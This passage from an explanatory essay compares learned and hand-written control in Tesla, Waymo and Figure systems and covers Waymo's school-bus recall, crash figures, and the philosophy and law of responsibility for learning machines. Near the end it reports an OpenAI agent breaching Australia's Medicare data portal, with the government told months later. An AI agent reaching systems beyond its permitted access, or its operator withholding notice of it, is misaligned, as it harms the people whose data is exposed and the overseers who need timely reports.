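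At a stop sign in the same demonstration, the car slowed down without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, so a network that copies people will learn to roll through. In 2022, Tesla had recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its hand-written software deliberately allowed rolling stops at some junctions, and it fixed the problem by switching that feature off. To correct a network, Tesla has to find recordings of drivers who do stop and give them more weight in training. At a rate of 0.5%, collecting 10,000 such recordings means searching through two million.

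Waymo relies more on knowledge that people supply. Its cars carry detailed maps, and besides cameras they have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo used to have a separate model for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, but it has merged these into a few large models. It now calls the old design "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. A separate safety layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This layer also uses machine learning.

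A driving system is end-to-end if one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says the company tried purely end-to-end systems and they could not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates, but gives no figures. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

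Waymo's and Tesla's systems are more alike than this dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, like Tesla, trains its main model end to end, so training can adjust every part of the model in response to errors in the final driving. But Waymo's model also produces outputs that people and other programs can check, such as a list of the objects around the car, and engineers can examine these when the car does something strange. Reddy writes in *A Case for Robot Learning* that robots built from separate modules have a similar advantage, because engineers can debug one module at a time, though such robots are often brittle.

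### Waymo and the school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

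The fault came from two parts of the software. An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no trouble around school buses until Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. Sculley and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a change to one part of a system disrupts an older part that depends on it.

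Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of a car driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. The update prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over not blocking the bus. Waymo didn't specify whether engineers wrote this priority in code or trained the model to follow it, but it resembles the exceptions McDermott added to R1. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

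The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA cited 19 incidents from the district's letter and asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 incidents by January, and that a district spokesperson said some of them came after the recall.

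At least one of the later incidents happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

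Here the car stopped correctly, but a person gave the wrong answer. A written rule against passing a bus with active signals would not have helped if the rule had relied on that answer. A stricter rule could keep the car still whenever it was unsure, but the car might then wait a long time behind a parked bus.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, also doubts Waymo's explanation of the earlier incidents. Waymo described cars that yielded and then moved off too soon, but Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show cars that never visibly slowed down. He had predicted that end-to-end learning would do well in ordinary traffic but be hard to correct in unusual situations. He thinks the incidents may be an example of this, though he calls the link to Waymo's software changes speculation.

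Koopman also compares Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the Austin drivers ticketed for passing a school bus did not get a second ticket that semester, while Waymo's roughly 200 local cars got 24 tickets. The comparison is a little unfair, since 200 cars with the same software are in effect one driver who meets far more buses than any person does. The shared software should also make correction easier, because a fix that works improves every car at once.

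Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had also worked with the school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

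Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches it. NHTSA's inquiry and the NTSB's investigation are both still open.

Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as a situation its cars couldn't yet handle, and to avoid them until it had proved that a fix worked. Waymo has done this with other faults. Its software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed freeway construction zones. These restrictions are patches too,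 but people made them outside the network.

### What the crash figures can show

Waymo's cars nevertheless have a good overall record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies that Waymo had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

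An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for Waymo, which had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the rate for human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

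Koopman points out that when developers keep retraining a system, miles driven with earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one. Waymo collected most of its miles with earlier versions of its software. The school-bus fault appeared after a routine update to cars that had already driven tens of millions of miles.

Tesla's figures are much harder to interpret. The company claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but a person is supervising and can often prevent a crash. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, disputes the claim in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, using federal crash reports. From January to September 2026, these list 950 crashes in which airbags went off in cars using Tesla's driver assistance, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than the distance driven.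 This may be partly because people now use FSD more in cities, where driving is harder.

In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counts 236 crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Some of these crashes involved Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. This count doesn't show who was at fault or how far the cars had driven, and in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from partly redacted records. Tesla also launched the Cybercab, a taxi meant to drive without supervision. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) writes that it had eight crashes in about two months.

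Waymo has better evidence of safety than Tesla, but the companies use different sensors, drive on different roads and give people different roles. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, so the evidence doesn't prove that Waymo's mix of learning, maps and checks is the better design.

### Robots that learned to keep their balance

Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, has made a change similar to Tesla's. Its *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a network with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ for balance and coordination. Engineers usually program walking and handling objects separately, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself and then reaches out. This is awkward because lifting something shifts the robot's balance.

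Helix 02 divides the work by speed instead. A slow network interprets the scene and instructions such as "carry the bowls to the counter". A faster one turns its output into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. The balance network then adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the balance network in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement, varying the simulated conditions so that the robot would also cope with the real world.

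In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. This is a big advance on the Texas team's 2019 robot, which needed people to hand it the dishes. But The Decoder notes that Figure doesn't give an error rate or the number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it is unclear how the robot would manage in a different kitchen.

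The number of attempts matters because the task consists of 61 actions. If the robot succeeded at each action 99% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish the task in 54% of attempts. At 95% per action, it would finish in only 4%. Figure says its robot can recover from some errors, which would improve these odds, but robots with very different success rates could each produce one successful video.

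There is even less evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Figure's *Helix* claims that an earlier version could pick up thousands of household objects it had never encountered, but this tests new objects more than new tasks. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0, in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model that had trained in the test homes. However, the chores were familiar kinds, such as putting dishes in a sink.

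Outside researchers who chose their own tasks got weaker results. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), Jie Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials with a version of π0, which on average got a little over 40% of the way through a task. Newer models may do considerably better, but a household robot that performed at this level would need constant supervision.

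### A data gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes this weakness mainly to a lack of data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute, day and night, that comes to 12.6 trillion words.

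Data for robots is much slower to collect. An hour of operating a robot by remote control produces only an hour of data. Online videos show what people do with their hands, but they don't record forces, and the exact movements are hard to recover. Simulation works well for running and acrobatics, but less well for handling objects.

Simulation can give a robot enough practice at balancing. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, so half a year of simulated time in each would add up to 100,000 years. But a simulated sponge or tangled cable may not behave like a real one, and training for longer would not correct the simulation's physics.

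Goldberg therefore wants to start with conventional engineering, using geometry, physics and written control code to make a robot good enough at one job that customers will buy it. The robot can then collect data while it works. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded and whose robots sort parcels. Reddy describes a different reason for keeping conventional methods. Russ Tedrake of MIT thinks purely end-to-end learning gives up the rigour and understanding of classical robotics. His team used simple linear models and control theory to get a robot to push chopped carrots across a cutting board.

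Waymo gives an idea of how far Goldberg's approach can go. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million miles amount to 13.5 million hours of driving, or about 1,500 years. This is only 1.5% of Goldberg's 100,000 years, although an hour of camera and lidar data isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Waymo's cars still drive well, so a robot may need far less than 100,000 years of data to learn one job. A robot meant to do any chore its owner thinks of probably needs much more data than a car does.

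Brooks also thinks robots are learning from the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies can't teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people, because dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He adds that learning succeeded in speech and vision partly because people had designed good ways to capture and prepare sound and images, and that no such tradition exists for touch.

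Figure has responded to part of this problem. Its newer robot has palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, and in company videos it unscrews a bottle cap and pushes exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe. But the 1,000 hours of human data behind its balance network record how people's joints moved, not what they felt by touch. Figure also gives no success rates for these tasks, so the videos weaken Brooks's prediction but don't refute it.

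### Where the patches went

Learning removed a lot of code that people would otherwise have had to maintain. Engineers at Tesla no longer have to write rules about roundabouts, and those at Figure don't have to decide how a robot should shift its weight when it lifts a bowl. But the systems still need repairs. Some of that work moved into collecting data, as when Tesla needs recordings of drivers who stop at stop signs. The rest moved to simulators, safety checks, maps and limits on where the machine may go, many of which people still write by hand.

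The new arrangement saves human effort. Waymo's Critic examines millions of miles of driving a week, which would take a very large staff to watch, and engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. This is a step towards the machine Sutton asked for, one that finds its own errors. But people decide what the Critic should count as bad driving, and a school district's cameras were needed to document many of the violations.

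Waymo's cars also improve only when the company releases a new version. A human driver can change their driving right after getting a ticket, but a robotaxi will repeat its mistake until the next update. Sutton would like the car to learn from the ticket too. But if every car kept learning on its own, each would soon differ from the version Waymo had tested, and engineers could no longer assume that a fault they had fixed in one car was gone from the rest.

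## Who answers for what the machine does

A car that kept learning on its own could injure somebody through a habit that its maker had never tested or even known about. The maker might object that it can't fairly answer for something the car taught itself. But it was often hard to say who should answer for a machine even when programmers wrote every line, so the maker would be wrong to assume that blame used to fall simply on whoever wrote the faulty line.

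### When people wrote every line

In 1996, when people still wrote most software by hand, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were causing more and more harm for which nobody answered, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning changes those barriers.

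The barrier of many hands arises when harm depends on decisions by many people, none of whom was in charge of the whole. If R1 got an order wrong, for instance, the fault could be in a rule, the parts database or the order itself, and different people looked after each.

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who studied the accidents, found that one person had written the software. Other people had also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer had left out hardware locks that protected patients from similar errors on an earlier model, and operators had got used to cryptic error messages that usually meant nothing serious.

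A second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards. Large programs always have some bugs, but an error that careful people would have missed is different from one caused by careless work. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, argues that talk of bugs in the Therac-25 case hid careless programming, a lack of testing and missing safety features.

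People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

All four barriers still exist, and Cooper and colleagues find that learning makes each of them harder to deal with.

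| Barrier | In a hand-written program | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Programmers, experts, hardware makers and operators | People who collect the data, and other companies whose trained models the developer adapts |
| Bugs | Mistakes in the code or the design | Errors that developers expect from any statistical model |
| Blaming the computer | "The computer did it" | Blaming chance, because training involves randomness |
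| Ownership without liability | Licence terms | Trade secrets that keep auditors out |

Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Out of 10,000 patients, it will misdiagnose about 600. If one of those 600 complains, the developers can reply that the program is performing as promised. If the patient won't accept that, the developers can call the error a bug. Either way, nobody takes responsibility for the error, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

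Developers can use chance as an excuse in the same way. Training the same network on the same images in a different order can produce a noticeably better or worse tumour detector. Developers can't control exactly what training produces, but they can train several versions, compare them and choose which one to sell.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel in Germany, thought that learning does more than make old problems worse. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

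1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it.
2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning in use.
4. So it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine does.

If the machine can't take the blame either, nobody can, and this is the responsibility gap.

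Matthias starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. An operating manual describes how a device will behave, which gives the operator control over it. A candle has no manual, but everybody knows how candles work. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

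A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The elevator also has to make some mistakes because it learns by trial and error.

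In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect it.

Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing gradually from a "coder" who controls every detail to a "creator of software organisms". People can't read a trained network the way they read an expert system's rules, but they can test it. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Sutton wants to build a learner that never stops learning, which makes it the hardest case for accountability.

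Matthias thought society needed such machines for jobs that no fixed program can do, so he didn't want to ban them. He thought society would instead have to change its morals and laws to deal with the gap.

Matthias overstates the contrast with written code by claiming that programmers can always identify, isolate and fix the errors in an ordinary program. XCON's maintainers could read every rule, but if control requires predicting every result, they had already lost it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations can also produce harm for which no individual is to blame, even without a learning machine.

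### What makers can predict

The makers of a learning machine can't predict single events, but they can often predict its average behavior. Matthias argues in a footnote that predicting averages doesn't help settle who is responsible, because errors can still happen even if 97% of elevators perform close to their best.

Knowing the error rate helps more than Matthias allows. The maker of the tumour detector doesn't know which patients will get a wrong diagnosis, but it knows to expect about 600 in 10,000. Somebody who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street doesn't know whom they will hit either, and we still blame them. Unlike dropping bricks, selling the detector may be the right decision, for example if doctors would make more mistakes. Either way, the people who decided to sell it can explain and defend their decision.

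Averages are less useful if the machine keeps learning after the sale, because the measured error rate describes the version the maker tested. The maker can still limit what the machine may learn to do. A fixed speed limit would have made the robot dog safer even if nobody had thought of galloping. Collision energy grows with the square of the speed, so halving the top speed cuts the energy to a quarter. To set such a limit, engineers only have to predict the worst that could happen within it, which is much easier than predicting what the dog will learn.

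This is possible because autonomy comes in degrees. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, defines one agent as autonomous from another to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. He adds that it can be autonomous in some respects and not in others. The robot dog could be free to choose how it walks but not its top speed.

Müller accepts that more autonomy means less control, but he considers the trade worthwhile because machines need autonomy to cope with places that nobody can fully describe in advance. He also thinks people could work with such machines by recognising their goals, as they do with one another. That may be optimistic, since the parents of the injured child might have recognised that the dog wanted to save power and still not have guessed that it would gallop.

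### Dogs, employees and other unpredictable agents

People have always relied on agents they can't fully predict. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) consider the debate about prediction and control a red herring, because cognitive science shows that people also have limited knowledge of, and control over, their own actions. If these limits ruled out responsibility, they would rule it out for people too.

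*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes two familiar comparisons. Some researchers compare a robot's owner to the owner of a trained animal. In many places, someone who knows that their dog bites is liable even for a bite nobody expected. They chose to keep the dog and could have muzzled it. Other researchers, including the philosopher Sven Nyholm, compare the people who direct a machine to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling every movement.

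Comparing robots to dogs and comparing them to employees both have weaknesses. People have thousands of years' experience with dogs and know roughly what the worst one can do, but they have no such experience with a new kind of robot. Unlike a robot, a human employee can also take some of the blame. But if a delivery driver hits a pedestrian, the company usually has to pay whether or not the driver feels guilty, so the employer's duty to pay, at least, applies fairly well to robots.

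Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply a similar idea to managers. If the manager of a car company knows that a vehicle's behaviour isn't predictable enough and puts it on public roads anyway, people can rightly blame the manager for a crash, because the manager knew about the danger even without predicting that particular crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that this applies to the engineers, who have less say in whether the car goes on sale.

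This reply is weaker if the maker took every reasonable precaution. In 2016 Müller and Thomas Simpson argued that such cases are acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse even when nobody did anything wrong, and society tolerates this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves out the hard part, deciding what counts as reasonable care for AI. If engineers decide, they may sincerely conclude that they did all anyone could expect, while the public disagrees. Courts faced the same difficulty with doctors and have moved away from relying only on the medical profession's opinion of what is acceptable.

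### Blame, explanation and payment

Matthias's remaining premise is that responsibility requires control. This is plausible for blame, but after an accident people also want to know what happened, and they may need money for medical bills.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams to distinguish answering for a harm from being to blame for it. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to call it bad luck and drive on. The parents can demand that the driver explain what happened and acknowledge being part of it. Kiener proposes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything right.

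If the lorry drives itself, many people meet this condition, including the engineers who wrote or trained the software, the testers, the staff who checked that it met the regulations, and the designers of the alerts. Kiener therefore thinks there is an abundance of responsible people and no gap. The barrier of many hands remains, because the parents may still not know whom to ask, and each person can refer them to somebody else. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many responsible people is difficult in practice.

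Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that "responsibility" covers several things, and they divide the gap into four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis |
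| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of a system |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. A remedy for one responsibility gap may not help with another. A program that explains its decisions might help the doctor, but explaining a crash afterward doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it. An insurance fund can compensate victims, but it may not make engineers more careful if it always pays and nobody questions them.

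Liability can encourage care if it falls on the right party. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is in the best position to prevent the harm, which means that this party must compensate victims even if nobody can show that it was careless. Suppose a company sells 100,000 household robots with a fault that will injure ten people, at a cost of $50,000 each, unless every robot has a $3 sensor. If the victims bear the cost, the company saves $300,000 by leaving out the sensors. If the company has to compensate them, leaving out the sensors costs it $500,000, so fitting them is cheaper. This is true even if the company doesn't know who will get hurt or how the robots learned the fault.

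The robot itself can't answer for what it does. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of giving robots a legal status of their own, as companies have. But a robot has no money unless people give it some, and threatening to fine it won't make its maker fit a sensor. Even if Weng is right that a developed machine has its own intelligence, that doesn't enable it to compensate anyone.

### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

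Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denies that the problem exists. Danaher summarises the argument as two cases. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand somebody to blame. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

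This is a fair point about blame, since people don't look for a culprit after every earthquake. But companies design, sell and profit from robots, unlike earthquakes. The injured person also still has medical bills, and showing that nobody deserves blame doesn't settle who should pay them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap, so philosophers still dispute Matthias's conclusion.

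Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome. His argument is about tragic choices, in which every option violates a real moral duty. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, can't save both. Danaher describes three ways people cope with this. They can persuade themselves that one option was clearly right, hand the choice to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person only moves the guilt. A machine feels no guilt, so if it makes the choice and nobody is responsible for the outcome, people are spared some of the suffering.

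Danaher's argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Somebody has to decide how the machine should choose between patients, and that person faces the same tragic choice for thousands of patients at once. Danaher admits that some designs make this burden heavier, and he claims only that some responsibility gaps are good. Most of the harm that household robots and cars cause doesn't involve tragic choices. A robot dog that knocks over a child, for example, fulfils no duty by doing so.

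### What the law has done

Legislators have mostly acted without waiting for philosophers to agree. They usually decide in advance who must answer for any harm a machine causes, so that a court doesn't have to determine who could have predicted it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and companies can't use contract terms to escape liability under it. This largely removes the barrier of ownership without liability for the harm the directive covers.

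Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to learn after the sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. Matthias used the same unpredictability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

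Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, including updates, or from a missing safety update. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, provided the injured person shows that it is likely.

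The directive still leaves some harm without a remedy. A manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive also covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so Matthias's executive would get no compensation for the missed meeting. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue people whose carelessness with AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

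California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is close to what Matthias's elevator manufacturer would argue. They aren't automatically liable, though. They can still present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault or that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so predictability can still matter in a negligence case.

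The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law in May of that year, but its main system isn't running yet. The government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. Under the act, a person at the wheel of a self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, though they must take over if the car signals them to. Before the car may drive itself on the road, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for the driving. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties.

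This is partly what Matthias recommends, because people with little control over the car bear little responsibility for its driving. But a company has agreed beforehand to answer for the driving, so there is no gap in responsibility. An earlier act, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from whoever is liable, so an injured person doesn't have to work out which of the many parties involved was at fault.

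In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver, George McGee, was using Tesla's Autopilot and looked down for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla blamed McGee. Cooper and colleagues had already cited Autopilot as an example of a company using "the human user as scapegoat", though McGee had been careless.

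In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment, which brought the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

The jurors considered how Tesla had designed Autopilot and warned drivers about its limits, which were human decisions. They didn't have to decide whether anyone at Tesla could have predicted this particular crash. They could also divide the fault by percentages, which let them hold each party responsible even though many were involved. But Autopilot didn't change its own driving while people used it, so the verdict doesn't resolve Matthias's hardest case.

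The US has no federal law on who answers for what a machine does. Transformer, an AI news publication, describes the main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As of 4 December 2026, the act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

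### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Nobody had much trouble deciding who should answer for the breach. The headline attributes it to OpenAI, though an agent carried it out. The problem was the delay before the Australian government heard about it. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which one party has to explain itself to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose penalties. The government is an obvious forum for a breach of its own health data, but it couldn't ask questions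 until it knew about the breach.

Delays like this can come from a failure of maintenance, when a company doesn't notice what its agent has done, or of accountability, when it notices and doesn't report it. Better monitoring might solve the first problem, but the second needs a legal deadline for telling those affected. In cases like this one, a duty to report incidents matters more than a right to compensation. The liability rules described above would do little for the people whose data were in the portal. The EU directive, for example, doesn't treat a loss of privacy by itself as damage. The harm was also minor, so hardly anyone would have had a reason to sue.

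### When the machine does its own repairs

None of the laws above requires a person to correct a machine's errors, so a machine could do all its own maintenance, as Sutton wanted, while its maker remained liable for the results. The EU directive comes close to requiring that the maker remain liable, because a manufacturer that still controls the software can't use later changes to it as a defence.

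Responsibility is less clear when the owner has done some of the teaching. Suppose a household robot has learned from its owner to carry hot pans quickly, and it burns a visitor. The maker decided how much an owner could change and whether to set a speed limit near people, but the owner encouraged the robot to hurry. A court could divide the fault between them, as the jury did in the Tesla case, but it would need to know what the robot was like when it left the factory and what it learned afterwards.

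That requires records. With a hand-written program, investigators can look up which version was running and read it. A robot that learns every day has a new version every day, and the one that burned the visitor may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. But keeping copies is affordable. A robot model with three billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a year of nightly copies would take about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Investigators could then run the copy from the night before the accident and compare it with earlier ones to find out when the habit began. They might still be unable to explain why it began, so the doctor's difficulty in explaining a diagnosis would remain.

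Active responsibility is the kind most at risk. Engineers who patch a program learn much about how it fails, as McDermott did from Digital's experts. If the machine finds and repairs its own errors, fewer people will have this knowledge, and those who remain may pay less attention because the machine seems to be working well. They could miss an error that the machine can't detect, such as a flaw in the test it uses to check itself. In the school-bus case, Waymo had to answer to regulators partly because a school district had its own cameras.

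Letting a machine maintain itself will probably weaken accountability unless people make other arrangements first. Somebody has to accept liability for the changes the machine makes to itself, keep copies of earlier versions and report serious errors to the people affected. Even then, sometimes no one will be to blame, because a careful company can release a machine that later learns something harmful that no one could have foreseen. The company can still pay the victim, explain what it knew and take the machine out of use until it has found the cause.
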